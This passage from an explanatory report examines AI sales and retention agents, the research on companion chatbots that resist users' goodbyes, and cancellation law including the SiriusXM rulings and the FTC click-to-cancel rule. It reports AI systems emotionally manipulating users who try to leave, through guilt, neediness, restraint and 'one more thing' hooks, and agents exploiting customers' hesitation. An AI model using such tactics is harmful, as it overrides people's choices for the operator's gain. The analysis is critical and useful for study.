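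Complaints are a weaker measure because dilution is worse here. *Selling in the Wild* counted complaints per 1,000 visitors, and 92% of visitors never spoke to Javo. The trial allowed a rise of 0.05 complaints per 1,000 visitors. If people who chat normally complain as often as everyone else, their complaints could have quadrupled before the trial reached that limit. The reported complaint rate also went down.

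Customers also can't complain about what they don't notice. In Salvi's experiment, more than three-quarters of the people who talked to the openly persuasive chatbot noticed no bias. Complaints can reveal rude or clumsy pressure, but they could fall if an agent learned to press people more subtly.

Satisfaction scores have a similar weakness, because customers can enjoy a conversation without buying something that suits them. Javo's customers rated the chat when it ended, before they had slept on the bed or stayed at the hotel. Salvi's participants enjoyed the chatbots more than the search page, but they were no more confident that their book was a good fit and no more likely to expect to read it.

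Regret is an imperfect guide to harm. Someone who picks the worse of two funds may never find out, and so never regret it. A buyer may also regret a good sofa because they have since moved house. People who didn't buy can have regrets too. If a shopper leaves without a mattress because the agent failed to mention the return policy, and sleeps badly for another year, that harm won't show up in returns or complaints.

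Salvi's second choice is closer to the right measure, because it shows whether people stand by a purchase after learning how the seller influenced it. A shop could similarly write to a random sample of buyers a month later, tell them what the agent had been trying to do, and offer free collection and a full refund. That would cost money, but neither the effort of a return nor ignorance of the influence would then stop buyers from sending a product back. Greubel's approach works where one option is clearly better, as when two subscription plans have the same features but different prices. A company could then count how often its agent led people to the more expensive plan.

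### The experiment that is still missing

These experiments show that agents can sell, and that a chatbot instructed to promote a product can change what people choose. But none of them randomised whether an agent acted on its estimate that a customer was hesitating, so they don't show whether hesitant customers do better or worse when it does.

No published experiment seems to have tested AI agents that exploit hesitation on customers making real purchases, though several have come close. The Japanese earphone study trained agents on customers' ratings of their own willingness, but it was small and nobody spent any money. *Persuasive or Neutral?* (Jirpongopas, Lutz and colleagues, 2025) reports a field experiment on the tone of an AI travel planner. *The AI Voice Assortment Problem* (Jia, Hu and colleagues, 2025) compares different ways for an AI caller to speak. Plain statements persuaded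 better than questions, and a gentle or stern tone worked better than a flirtatious one. In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (2025), people who said goodbye to a companion chatbot were randomly assigned to receive one of several pressure messages or none, but the chatbot wasn't selling anything.

We can't answer this question from records of past sales conversations, because agents tend to reassure people who already have doubts. This can make reassurance look harmful even when it helps. Chen earlier tried to draw causal conclusions from such records, and calls those attempts "doomed".

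A better experiment would have an agent estimate hesitation in every conversation but use the estimate in only half of them, chosen at random. The researchers would then compare how many hesitant customers in each half bought, how many returned the product within a year, and how many would undo the purchase once they knew what the agent had done. It would be hard to justify ordering an agent to exploit people's doubts for research, but a company whose agent already uses such estimates would only have to stop using them for some customers.

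Such a trial would be large but feasible. It would need about 6,700 buyers in each half to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in returns from 4% to 5%. If 11% of hesitant customers bought, as with Javo's chatters on the staffed websites, each half would need roughly 60,000 conversations with such customers. If only 5% bought, each half would need about 135,000. For comparison, Javo talked to 452,000 visitors in five months.

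## What do AI agents do when a customer tries to leave?

Retention conversations tend to follow the same order. The agent recognises that the customer wants to cancel, asks why, makes an offer to keep them and responds if they refuse it. Then it cancels the subscription or hands the customer to a person. At each step, the agent can estimate how firmly the customer has decided.

Companies that sell retention agents assume that many customers are still open to persuasion. In *How AI can help retain customers at the cancellation point in 2026*, written for the vendor eesel, Teen estimates that 10% to 40% of people who click "cancel" haven't fully decided, which would mean that at least 60% have.

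### The steps of a retention conversation

AI systems can now detect cheaply and fairly reliably when a customer wants to leave. Weisser and Lukassen (2026), in *Detecting Churn Intent in Customer Chatbots*, tested 25 systems on 317 cases, each pairing a short message with a company. The pairing matters because a customer who writes "I want to switch from Swisscom to Salt" wants to leave Swisscom and join Salt. The best systems had F1 scores of 0.93 to 0.95 out of 1. Most of them were typed decision models, a new kind of model that gives a probability for each permitted answer instead of writing text. One of the best answered in 0.3 seconds and cost about a cent per 1,000 messages, so a company can afford to check everything its customers write.

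Crowdworkers wrote the test messages, and 39% of the cases expressed a wish to leave. Real customers are often vaguer, and a much smaller share of them want to leave, so a larger share of the alarms would be false in real use.

The test also gives the same label to customers who intend to leave and customers who are "seriously considering" it. That is enough for a company that only wants to know when to make an offer, but the label doesn't show whether the customer has decided. The model's probability doesn't show this either. A score of 0.6 reflects uncertainty about whether the message fits the definition, and "I'm thinking of leaving" could correctly score 0.99.

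Next, the agent asks why. Web pages did this before AI agents. Paddle, a payments company, sells a cancellation page that shows a survey, a reminder of the product's value and an offer. Churnkey, another vendor, advises companies to let people pick a reason from a fixed list with one tap. An AI agent can accept an answer in the customer's own words, which reveals much more. Suppose the subscriber with the $30 streaming plan replies, "It's expensive and I never watch it, though my daughter loves the cartoons." This reveals why the subscriber wants to leave, but also what might make them feel guilty about leaving. The agent could mention the $15 plan and check that it includes the cartoons, or play on that guilt by asking how the daughter will take the news.

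The customer's reason for leaving also guides the choice of save offer. StateSet's *AI Commerce Agent* describes an agent that works out the reason, then offers a discount, a delay or product advice. Churnkey recommends asking customers who are switching to a competitor about their decision rather than chasing them with discounts, because the company will learn more that way.

Some agents offer a discount without asking why the customer wants to leave. In a sample chat in Yuma AI's *Turn cancellation requests into saved subscribers with AI*, the customer writes, "I'd like to cancel," and the agent replies, "How about 20% off your next 3 months?" The customer in the sample is delighted, and a real one might be too if money was the problem, but anyone else would have to refuse the discount and ask to cancel again.

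Sierra says that some of its agents create offers during the conversation, rather than only choosing from a fixed list, to "maximize mutual value". The price could then depend on how hesitant a customer seems. An agent looking for the smallest discount likely to keep each customer might offer the $30 plan for $25 to someone who wrote "I think I want to cancel" and for $15 to someone who wrote "cancel it", so the customer who expressed doubt would pay more. Sierra doesn't describe its agents doing this.

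If the customer refuses the offer, the agent has to decide whether to try again. Simba Voice's *Designing AI Agents That Cancel Subscriptions Honestly* advises vendors' clients that one offer is generally fine, but several offers or persistent pushback amount to a dark pattern. This rule is also sensible for an agent that estimates hesitation, because a subscriber who answers the offer with "no, I don't think so" has now asked to leave twice, and the repeated request is better evidence of what they want than the soft wording.

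Finally, the agent cancels the subscription or hands the customer over to staff. Simba Voice lists several ways to obstruct the customer without persuasion, such as demanding more proof of identity than at sign-up, telling them to phone during business hours, or leaving it unclear whether the subscription has ended. StateSet's agent carries out the customer's choice itself and involves staff only for exceptions to policy or compliance checks. A handover can help someone with a disputed bill, but someone who has just refused an offer may only have to explain themselves again to a person who makes another one.

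### What companies have deployed

Most of the public information about working retention agents comes from the companies that sell them. One of these companies, Sierra, describes two clients without naming them. The first, a "well-known entertainment brand", has an agent that handles "cancel-intent calls" by listening to the customer's concerns and presenting relevant offers. Sierra reports that save rates are up but gives no figure. The second, a travel platform, uses an agent to explain benefits and alternatives to members who are unsure about their plans. Sierra credits this agent with a 5% increase in members keeping their plans.

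InfiniteWatch's *Save More, Discount Less* (2026) describes a telecoms operator that receives 18,500 cancellation calls a month. With an AI voice agent, the operator's save rate rose from 61% to 73% of connected calls. The share of calls with a discount offer fell by 17 percentage points, and the operator kept $1.27 million in annual revenue.

These figures are hard to reconcile. If the agent handled all 18,500 calls, it would have saved about 2,200 more customers each month, and $1.27 million would come to only $48 a year per customer saved. Perhaps far fewer calls connected, or the revenue figure covers only customers saved in one month. InfiniteWatch keeps the operator's name confidential, so outsiders can't check. They also can't tell whether the agent needed fewer discounts because it solved more problems or because it argued harder.

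SiriusXM's agent Harmony is the best-documented named example. Sierra and SiriusXM first used it for chats about refreshing a car radio's signal, making payments and updating billing details, not for retention. It now also manages subscriptions. SiriusXM is the first company to adopt Sierra's Agent Data Platform, which gives Harmony a memory. Sierra expects that once the platform is fully in place, SiriusXM will combine what listeners have told Harmony with the company's other records.

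Sierra presents this memory as a way to give better support and recommend programmes, and its accounts of Harmony don't mention save offers. There is also no public evidence that Harmony used the scripts at issue in New York's case over SiriusXM's cancellation process. But a retention agent with such a memory would have a record that a subscriber had complained about the price in March and accepted a discount the year before. It could use that record to spare the subscriber from explaining the problem again, or to identify them as someone who can be pressed into staying.

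SiriusXM's history also shows why an agent can't always take a request to cancel literally. According to The Desk's *SiriusXM plots turnaround through more sports, fewer discounts* (2026), long-term customers have often won large discounts by phoning and threatening to leave. An agent trained on those calls might learn to treat "I want to cancel" as a request for a discount, even though many callers did want to cancel.

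The company is now cutting back on these discounts and selling cheaper plans, including a $5-a-month sports package. When customers can see a cheap plan on the website, they don't need to threaten to cancel to get a lower price, so the agent doesn't need to guess whether they're bluffing. SiriusXM (2026) reported a record-low churn rate (the share of customers who leave) of 1.4% among its paying subscribers for the second quarter of 2026. Because plans and discounts were changing at the same time, that figure can't show whether Harmony helped.

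### When people say goodbye to a companion app

Researchers have studied attempts to leave more closely in companion apps, whose chatbots offer friendship, romance or emotional support. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* found that people said goodbye in 12% to 23% of conversations across three datasets, more often after long chats. It then tested how six popular apps respond to a goodbye.

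The researchers held 200 conversations with each app. GPT-4o played the user for four exchanges, and then the researchers sent a farewell such as "I think I'll log off now." The paper's abstract calls these "1,200 real farewells", but only the apps' replies were real.

Two readers judged whether each reply was emotionally manipulative. PolyBuzz's replies were manipulative 59% of the time, Talkie's 57%, Replika's 31%, Character.ai's 26.5% and Chai's 13.5%. None of the replies from Flourish, a wellness app made by a public benefit corporation, were manipulative. The paper's main figure of 37% is the average without Flourish, and the average for all six apps is 31%.

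The readers found six tactics, and some replies used more than one. The table also includes results from two later experiments with people.

| Tactic | Example or description | Share of manipulative replies | Messages sent after goodbye | Intention to quit the app (0–100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leaving too soon | "You're leaving already?" | 34% | 0.98 | 48 |
| Emotional neglect | "Please don't leave, I need you!" | 21% | 0.93 | 70 |
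| Pressure to respond | "I didn't even get an answer!" | 20% | 1.46 | 60 |
| Fear of missing out | "before you go, I want to say one more thing" | 16% | 3.60 | 43 |
| Restraint | "No, you're not going" | 13% | 1.59 | 74 |
| Ignoring the goodbye | Carries on as before | 3% | Not tested | Not tested |
| Neutral reply | A plain goodbye | – | 0.23 | 46 |

In the experiment on continued use, 1,161 US adults chatted with a bot called Jessie for 15 minutes and then had to say goodbye. Jessie gave a neutral reply or used one of five tactics, and people could leave or carry on for up to ten minutes. Every tactic kept people longer than the neutral reply did. They stayed longest when Jessie hinted that it had one more thing to say, averaging 98 seconds, compared with 16 after a neutral reply. The paper's headline claim that such tactics raised engagement "by up to 14×" refers to the number of messages.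 The ratio is so large partly because people who got a neutral reply sent almost none.

Many of the extra messages were further attempts to leave. The researchers read 250 conversations in which people had replied to one of the five tactics, and in 75% of them the person said again that they were leaving. About 43% replied politely, and 15% objected. Anger helped explain why people sent more messages, but not why they stayed longer. Curiosity explained much of the appeal of the "one more thing" hint. Guilt and enjoyment did not explain the tactics' effects, though guilt may take longer than 15 minutes to develop. In another experiment, with 1,160 people, the hint worked just as well after five minutes of chat as after 15.

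To test whether these tactics drive customers away, the researchers showed 1,137 people a short exchange with an invented app and asked whether they would stop using it. Neediness and restraint made people much more likely to say they would quit. The "one more thing" hint made no significant difference, although people rated it as more manipulative than the neutral reply. A company that tracked customers' reactions would therefore probably drop the crudest tactics and keep the most effective one. However, the participants only imagined using the app and saw the tactic once. Someone who saw the same hint every evening might tire of it.

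### What carries over to subscriptions

A streaming service that prevents a cancellation gains $30 a month, which is worth more than the minute or two of attention a companion app gains by delaying a goodbye. Jessie's users who lost patience could leave as they wanted by pressing a button to end the chat, but a subscriber who closes the chat in anger still hasn't cancelled.

The experiment's numbers probably don't apply to customers cancelling a service. Participants said goodbye because the researchers had told them to, and some may have been happy to stay. A subscriber who has taken the trouble to contact the company has a stronger reason to leave. A phone company's agent also couldn't plausibly write "I exist solely for you", as Jessie did.

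Politeness and curiosity are more likely to work in both settings, since they affected people who had known the chatbot for only a few minutes. A streaming service's agent might write, "Before I cancel, there's something on your account you should see." That could be useful if it refers to the $15 plan, but an agent designed to inform the subscriber would name the plan and its price immediately, so they could refuse without asking what it was.

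The companion apps also pressed users who had shown no doubt. "It's time for me to head out" is a clear statement, so a better detector of hesitation wouldn't have prevented the replies. The researchers couldn't tell whether the developers had asked for this behaviour or it had emerged from training. Flourish's record suggests that a developer can avoid it.

### Do retention attempts keep customers?

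There seems to be no published controlled trial of an AI agent in cancellation conversations. *Behavioural Effects of Agentic Messaging* (Jeunen and Wheeler, 2025) describes the nearest equivalent, a two-month trial on a financial app during a tax season. An AI system decided how to message each user, and unsubscribes were 21% lower than with the app's usual rule-based campaigns. Jeunen and Wheeler both work at Aampe, which sells such systems. The system sent messages rather than holding conversations, so the result is weak evidence about how an agent should answer someone who asks to leave.

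Field experiments without AI agents have produced mixed results, and they too involve customers whom the company approached first. In *Target the Ego or Target the Group*, a telecoms company randomly put some of the customers it thought likely to leave on a list to be phoned. This cut the share who left by 1.9 percentage points, from 17.2%. Helping customers when they first sign up may prevent more of them from leaving. *Proactive Customer Education, Customer Retention, and Demand for Technology Support* reports a 2011 experiment in which a cloud computing provider showed 366 new customers how to use the basic features. Compared with other new customers, half as many left in the first week, and they asked about 20% fewer questions.

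Contacting customers can also drive them away. In *The Perils of Proactive Churn Prevention Using Plan Recommendations*, Ascarza, Iyengar and Schleicher (2016) ran an experiment with a South American mobile phone company and 64,147 of its customers who regularly spent more than their plans covered. The company phoned a random 54,089 of them to recommend a plan with a higher fixed fee that would have lowered their total bill, and offered $15 of extra credit a month for three months if they switched. Only 828 accepted. Over the next three months, 10.0% of this group left, compared with 6.4% of the rest, which means the campaign lost the company roughly 1,900 customers.

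Ascarza and colleagues found support for two explanations, that the call interrupted customers' habit of staying and that it drew attention to how much they had been overspending. Both could happen when an AI agent contacts customers because it has detected a "wobble moment", as Sierra recommends. If the detector is wrong, the contact may create doubt in a customer who had none.

The campaign failed for the company but may not have failed for its customers, since some of those who left had just learned that they were paying too much and may have found a better deal elsewhere. A trial of an AI retention agent would therefore need to follow the customers who leave as well as those who stay.

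## How far may a company go in talking a customer out of cancelling?

In the United States, a company may make an offer to a customer who asks to cancel. It is less clear how many offers it may make, or how long the customer has to listen before the charges stop. Some of the most detailed answers come from New York's case against SiriusXM. The case concerned human agents following a script, not the AI agent Harmony, but the judges' reasoning would also apply to an AI agent that works through a list of offers before it cancels the subscription.

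### The SiriusXM script

New York's attorney general, Letitia James, sued SiriusXM in December 2023. People could subscribe without talking to anyone, but they had to cancel through a live agent by phone or chat. Fortune's *SiriusXM is sued by New York for its deliberately 'frustrating process'* (2023) gave the average phone wait as 11.5 minutes. The state objected to a six-part script and to agents who kept asking departing customers about their listening habits. It alleged that agents asked so they could try to keep the customer with preselected offers, according to LexBlog's *New York Attorney General Sirius XM customers frustrated when trying to cancel* (2024). SiriusXM called the allegations baseless and said it offered a "variety of options" for cancelling, according to KION's *SiriusXM sued for allegedly trapping customers in unwanted subscriptions*.

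Much of the evidence in *People v Sirius XM Radio Inc* (2024), a case in the New York Supreme Court (a trial court), came from the company's own training material, which the judge, Lyle Frank, quoted. It told agents to use their judgement about the maximum number of offers, "usually 4 or 5", and some subscribers heard as many as seven in one call. It also told agents to "think of every 'No' simply as a request for more information". SiriusXM rewarded agents partly for how many customers stayed after saying they wanted to cancel, much as Sierra's clients may pay Sierra for each subscriber it persuades to stay.

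SiriusXM replied that many people who phone to cancel really want a lower price. This is believable because long-term customers had often won large discounts by threatening to leave. It is a good reason to make one offer, and perhaps a second to someone who is obviously haggling, but not to make five. If the company had stated its best price at the start, the bargain hunters could have taken it, and everyone else would have had to refuse only once.

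The defence also relied on agents being able to judge whether a caller had firmly decided to cancel or might still be persuaded to stay. Other training material told them to be "fast, friendly, and efficient" with a customer who "simply no longer wants SiriusXM", and not to frustrate such people with more offers. An AI agent makes the same kind of judgement when it infers hesitation. But an agent who treats every "no" as a request for information will seldom conclude that a caller has decided, especially if the agent is rewarded for keeping customers.

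### Frustrating but not deceptive

SiriusXM defeated four of the state's five claims. Three were about fraud or deception. SiriusXM told customers that they could cancel at any time. The state considered this misleading because customers first had to sit through the script. The company answered that it had "never promised cancellation without conversation".

Frank agreed with SiriusXM in November 2024. New York's fraud law protects even "the ignorant, the unthinking, and the credulous", but customers had learned when they signed up that they would have to speak to an agent to cancel, and the process worked as described. "It may be frustrating, but it is not deceptive," Frank wrote. A company can therefore wear its customers down without breaking these New York laws, as long as it doesn't mislead them about what cancelling involves.

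The state also argued that the policies created "an atmosphere conducive to fraud" by leaving agents room to evade clear requests to cancel. Frank accepted that rewarding agents for keeping customers could create such an atmosphere. But the state hadn't shown that one actually arose, and SiriusXM produced training material to the contrary, including a reminder that it was fine to let a customer leave.

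Kindly worded instructions might protect a company less if its AI agent learned from past conversations that pressing customers keeps them from cancelling. A state could compare the instructions with transcripts of what the agent said.

The fourth claim failed because of the word "or" in New York's law on automatic renewals, which required a company to provide a toll-free number, an email address, in some cases a postal address, "or another cost-effective, timely, and easy-to-use mechanism" for cancelling. The state read this as requiring every method to be easy to use, but Frank held that the toll-free number was enough by itself. The appeal judges later agreed in the Appellate Division, First Department's *Matter of People v Sirius XM Radio Inc* (2025), because in their view the phrase describes a means of communication and not what happens once the customer gets through. On that reading,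 a company complied by providing a toll-free number, however many offers its agents made to customers who called.

### What makes cancelling "simple"?

The state won its fifth claim, under ROSCA, the Restore Online Shoppers' Confidence Act. Congress passed this law in 2010 to deal with negative options sold online. These are sales terms under which, as Rijo (2026), in *Explaining negative option billing*, puts it, a seller treats a customer's silence as consent. A subscription that renews until the customer stops it is the usual example. The seller must do three things, which the Federal Trade Commission sets out in the FTC's *Rule Concerning the Use of Prenotification Negative Option Plans* (2026):

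- disclose all the important terms clearly before taking the customer's billing details
- get the customer's express informed consent before charging them
- provide "simple mechanisms" for stopping the charges.

ROSCA doesn't define "simple", and SiriusXM argued that this made the law unconstitutionally vague. Frank pointed out that courts apply a relaxed test of vagueness to economic regulation. The FTC had also issued guidance, but it didn't list every forbidden tactic because it feared giving companies "a road map to tomorrow's deception".

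That 2021 guidance led Frank to ask two main questions. The first was whether cancelling was at least as easy as signing up. It clearly wasn't, because customers could join without an agent, but to cancel they had to wait for one and then go through an evaluation and a series of offers. An AI agent would remove most of the waiting, but not the evaluation or the offers.

The second question was whether SiriusXM's attempts to save the subscription caused unreasonable delay. The company argued that the guidance permits more than one offer in some circumstances. Frank agreed, but found that SiriusXM made so many offers that the delay was unreasonable. The policies that had survived the fraud claims therefore violated ROSCA, because a company can be open about its cancellation process without making it simple.

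Both sides appealed, and in November 2025 the appeal judges unanimously upheld the whole ruling. They took "simple" to mean straightforward and convenient, citing ROSCA's plain language, its legislative history and earlier cases. They held that SiriusXM's process was neither, because it used a "multi-tiered script, multiple save offers, and pressure tactics" to move people to a new plan. This reading doesn't depend on the FTC's guidance, so it would survive a change in that guidance. It also doesn't depend on how long cancelling takes, which matters for AI agents because they can make seven offers very quickly. But a New York court's reading of a federal law doesn't bind federal courts or courts in other states, so judges elsewhere may interpret "simple" differently.

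The victory was also limited. The state could not recover money for customers outside New York, because they had dealt with agents in the Philippines and no part of those conversations took place in New York. It made no difference that SiriusXM had designed the process at its New York headquarters.

### Does a company have a right to make its case?

SiriusXM argued that a limit on offers during cancellation would violate its freedom of speech. The US Constitution protects commercial speech, though less strongly than political speech, and such offers may be true and useful.

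Frank gave two replies. First, the Constitution protects commercial speech only if it is about something lawful and does not mislead, and several of the state's claims alleged that SiriusXM had misled people. Second, a law that regulates what a company does may incidentally restrict what the company says.

The first reply does little to support the claim on which the state won, since Frank found nothing misleading in the process. The defense of that claim therefore depends on the second reply, which mostly succeeds. ROSCA allows SiriusXM to say that a cheaper plan exists, but forbids it to go on charging people who want to leave until they have listened to the case for staying. SiriusXM could make the same offers on its website, or by email after the subscription had ended, without delaying any cancellations. A law that banned a true offer even when it delayed nobody would be harder to defend.

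Trade groups raised the same objection to the FTC's plans for a federal rule. In its Federal Register reply, the FTC cited a 2004 decision that upheld the national do-not-call list. That list lets people refuse sales calls in advance, so it is a fair comparison for a customer who has already said "no" to an offer, but a weaker one for a customer who has only said "I think I want to cancel" and hasn't yet heard about the $15 plan.

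### Why the court banned a combination

After the appeal, the state asked for an order to stop SiriusXM from breaking ROSCA again. The company objected that it had already streamlined cancellation for New York customers and that the proposed order was too vague. In *People v Sirius XM Radio LLC* (2026), Justice Frank of the New York Supreme Court ruled that a court may issue an injunction even after a company has stopped the conduct at issue, and he granted one on 1 April 2026. The order bars SiriusXM from combining a multi-stage script, repeated save offers and pressure to switch plans when New Yorkers who subscribed online try to cancel.

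Frank agreed with SiriusXM that an order simply to obey ROSCA would have been too vague for the company to know what to avoid. The actual order is clear enough because it repeats the "specific combination of tactics" that the appeal judges had already condemned. No judge had ruled on a single offer or a script without pressure, so Frank had no finding to support banning either.

The order against SiriusXM joins the three tactics with "and", so the company could drop the script, keep making several offers, and argue that the injunction no longer applies. The state could still bring a new claim that the cancellation process wasn't simple. None of the rulings defines "pressure tactics". The clearest example in the record is the instruction to treat "no" as a request for more information, which an AI agent could follow without a script.

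Frank also ordered SiriusXM to hand over records of New York customers who subscribed online between January 2019 and November 2024, including their attempts to cancel, their payments and the date they last used the service. SiriusXM had argued that these records were irrelevant because its customers had lost only the time they spent cancelling. The state said it would probably seek the fees that people paid after they tried to cancel and gave up.

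The two views lead to very different sums. Suppose the subscriber with the $30 streaming plan gives up on cancelling during a long chat in January and leaves in July. They have lost perhaps 15 minutes and paid another $180. If courts count the $180, a company would owe money for some of the saves it reports as successes. Frank accepted only that the records could be relevant, and left the amount for a later hearing.

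### The federal click-to-cancel rule

The FTC has been trying to write clearer national rules since 2019. Its existing Negative Option Rule dates from 1973 and covers only plans such as book-of-the-month clubs, in which the seller announces each item and sends it unless the customer declines. The FTC estimated in 2024 that 25 sellers were subject to it.

The strictest suggestion came from a commenter named Hoofnagle, whom the FTC cited when it proposed a new rule in 2023. Under a "one-time 'no' rule", a company would have to accept a customer's first request to cancel and then end the conversation without trying to change the customer's mind. The name is a little misleading, because the rule would forbid even one offer to get the customer to stay.

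The FTC's own, milder proposal would have required a company to cancel immediately unless the customer gave "unambiguously affirmative consent" to hear an offer, according to the law firm Steptoe's *FTC Proposes Major Expansion of Negative Option Rule*. An agent could have asked, "Would you like to hear about cheaper plans before I cancel?" If the customer said no, the agent would have had to cancel.

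More than 16,000 comments followed. One person wrote of losing at least 30 hours to "retention specialists". Businesses objected that customers might miss a lower price or not understand what they would lose by cancelling. Some also pointed out that asking permission before making offers adds a step to a process that is supposed to be simple. It does, but the step is small, since the customer can answer in one word and could be spared several offers.

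The FTC nevertheless dropped the provision from its final rule in 2024. It said that companies often used attempts to keep customers simply as a barrier to cancelling, but that the provision might also keep useful information from customers, and that any revision would need another round of comments. It added that making customers "jump through unreasonable hoops" would still break the requirement for a simple way to cancel.

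The rest of the rule could have changed AI retention agents more than the abandoned provision. Cancelling had to be at least as easy as signing up and possible through the same medium. A company also couldn't make customers who had signed up online deal with "a live or virtual agent" to cancel, unless they had used one to join. The US Chamber of Commerce asked the FTC to confirm that web chat was an acceptable way to cancel for customers who had signed up online. The FTC refused because sellers had used chats and text messages for the same abuses as phone calls.

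Under this rule, a streaming service could have offered its AI agent to people who wanted help, but it would have needed a cancel button for everyone who had joined by filling in a form. But a company that used an AI agent to sell the subscription could have required customers to cancel through an agent, as long as cancelling was as easy as joining.

The federal appeals court for the Eighth Circuit struck down the rule on 8 July 2025, six days before businesses had to comply with all of it. Gym companies, marketing firms and insurers had sued to stop it, and Bode, in *click to cancel*, attributes their success to a court stocked with Trump appointees. The court ruled on procedural grounds, because the FTC had failed to carry out a preliminary analysis of the rule's costs, benefits and alternatives. The decision therefore doesn't establish that companies have a right to make save offers, or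 that ROSCA permits SiriusXM's script.

In March 2026 the FTC restarted its rulemaking with an advance notice, which asks for evidence before the agency proposes anything. Complaints about negative options had risen from at least 33 a day in late 2020 to more than 90 a day in 2025. Comments closed on 13 April. The law firm Covington's *FTC Launches New Rulemaking on the Negative Option Rule* (2026) says the FTC could then propose a new rule, suggest particular amendments or do nothing further. The notice imposes no new duties, so ROSCA remains the main federal law on cancelling online subscriptions, and the word "simple" in it is still undefined.

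In the notice, the FTC asks good questions about saves, including how many customers accept them, how much money those customers save, and how much longer it takes to cancel after refusing one. Companies with AI agents could answer these three from their own records. The FTC also asks whether saves lead to lower prices or stop people from moving to a competitor. It asks as well what part outside suppliers such as subscription managers play in obeying the law, a question that vendors of retention agents will also have to answer.

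### What the Amazon case adds

Without a new rule, the FTC relies on lawsuits. The best known ended in September 2025, when Amazon agreed to pay $2.5 billion over its Prime membership, with $1.5 billion going to customers and $1 billion to the government as a penalty. The FTC had accused Amazon of signing people up without their consent and making it hard to cancel. Its complaint described a cancellation process of four pages, six clicks and fifteen options, which Amazon staff had nicknamed "Iliad" after Homer's epic about the long Trojan War.

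The settlement requires Amazon to let members cancel by the method they used to join, without difficulty, cost or delay. It shows what the FTC will demand and how much obstruction can cost, but it binds only Amazon. Eight days before the settlement, a judge had ruled against Amazon for collecting billing details before disclosing Prime's terms, but that ruling didn't settle whether the cancellation process was simple. The much smaller SiriusXM case is more useful to a company that wants to know how many offers its agent may make.

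The FTC's March notice lists several newer cases, including 2025 lawsuits against Uber and the gym chain LA Fitness. The only 2026 case on the list is against JustAnswer, a website that sells answers from experts. It is mainly about whether customers knew that a small joining fee would start a monthly subscription, so it adds little on obstructing cancellation. New lawsuits and settlements show that the FTC still enforces ROSCA, but neither an accusation nor a settlement resolves the legal question.

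### Rules in California, New York City, the UK and the EU

Other governments have gone further than Congress, or are about to.

| Place | Main requirement | Start date |
|---|---|---|
| California | Customers must be able to cancel at any point during a save offer | Contracts made, amended or extended from 1 July 2025 |
| European Union | Websites and apps need a function for withdrawing from a contract during the cooling-off period | 19 June 2026 |
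| New York City | Cancelling must be as easy as signing up | 1 October 2026 |
| United Kingdom | Leaving must be straightforward, with no unnecessary steps | Set by regulations; the government postponed it from spring 2026 to autumn 2026 at the earliest |

California deals with save offers most directly. Under section 17602 of its Business and Professions Code, a company may offer a customer who is trying to cancel a discount, another benefit or information about the effects of cancelling. If it does so online, it must show a prominent "click to cancel" button or link for as long as the offer is displayed. On the phone, it must first tell customers that they can complete the cancellation at any time by saying they want to cancel, and it must process the cancellation promptly once they say so.

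This rule neatly solves the problem that defeated the FTC's proposal. The company doesn't need permission to mention a cheaper plan, so customers who would want the plan hear about it. But customers decide how long the sales pitch lasts, and nobody has to judge whether they are really hesitating. The rule also suits AI agents, because a button beside the chat works whatever the agent says. It helps people less if they see the button but feel rude using it while the agent is still talking.

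New York City announced its rule in July 2026. *Mamdani announces new Click-to-Cancel rule for New York City* (Campbell, 2026) describes it as a revival of the lost federal protection. The rule requires companies to make subscriptions as easy to cancel as to start (Hanford-Ostmann and Barrett, 2026, *NYC's click-to-cancel rule takes effect Oct. 1*). Because it compares cancelling with joining, it is strictest on the companies that make joining easiest. A service that signs people up with two clicks will find it hard to defend a cancellation conversation that includes three offers. If joining requires a long phone call, cancelling could lawfully take longer too.

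Under the UK's Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024, each step in cancelling a subscription must be reasonably necessary to end the contract. The test doesn't compare leaving with joining. Customers don't need to reject a discount to end a contract, so an agent that won't cancel until the customer has answered an offer would probably fail. An offer next to a working cancel button would probably pass because it adds no step. The Act also gives subscribers new cooling-off periods, for instance when a free trial turns into a paid subscription.

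People in the EU have 14 days to withdraw from most contracts made online, without giving a reason. Directive 2023/2673 requires a clearly labelled function for this, with wording such as "withdraw from contract here". The customer identifies themselves and the contract, then confirms the withdrawal, and the company must acknowledge it. The process doesn't require the customer to talk to an agent. But the function covers only the withdrawal period, so it wouldn't help a subscriber who has been paying for four years.

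### What may an agent say to the $30 subscriber?

Suppose the subscriber joined the streaming service on its website in two minutes, without talking to anyone. They write to the service's AI agent, "I think I want to cancel."

A single offer is probably lawful under ROSCA. The agent could mention the $15 plan and the free pause, and ask whether the subscriber wants either one or would rather cancel now. This adds a few seconds, and nothing in the SiriusXM rulings condemns it. In California, the service would also have to show a cancel button beside the chat. The FTC's abandoned proposal would have required the agent to ask permission before describing either option. The bigger legal risk is making the subscriber use the chat to cancel, since Frank's first objection to SiriusXM was that people needed an agent to cancel but not to join.

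Suppose the subscriber answers, "No, I don't think so," and the agent offers three months at half price. ROSCA sets no maximum number of offers, and Frank accepted that more than one can be permissible, so this second offer isn't automatically unlawful. The service could argue that the offer took five seconds. But the agent responded to a refusal by making another offer, as SiriusXM's training recommended. Under New York City's standard, the service would have to explain why cancelling involves turning down two offers when signing up involved none. In California, if the subscriber had told a voice agent "just cancel," the service would have to cancel promptly, and the second offer would be an obstruction.

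A company that wants to mention both the cheaper plan and the half-price deal can put them in one message, so that the subscriber has to refuse only once.

In the last case, the agent asks a question only because the subscriber sounded unsure. None of these rules mentions inferred hesitation, so whether they allow the question depends on how it affects the cancellation. The FTC accepted in 2024 that a company may ask customers to confirm that they want to cancel, as long as this doesn't make leaving much harder than joining. "Would you like me to cancel it now?" is a reasonable way to confirm after "I think I want to cancel", and the subscriber can cancel by typing "yes".

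Asking "What do you usually like to watch?" makes cancelling harder if the agent won't continue without an answer. SiriusXM's agents asked about listening habits to choose their next offer, and those questions were part of the process that the courts found too complicated. If the agent asks such questions only of people who sound unsure, a subscriber who writes "I think I want to cancel" faces a longer process than one who writes "cancel my subscription", even though both may be equally sure. The service can avoid this by making the question optional and leaving the cancel button where it was, so that people who want a recommendation can answer and people who sounded unsure only out of politeness can cancel.

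## When does using a buyer's doubt to close a sale break the law?

In both the United States and the European Union, sellers may notice that a customer is unsure, but they may not lie to that customer. European law also covers pressure that involves no lie, while American law mostly does not. Undecided shoppers have to rely on general consumer law, most of which is older than AI sales agents, whereas subscribers who want to cancel are protected by specific laws such as ROSCA.

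### Deception and unfairness in the United States

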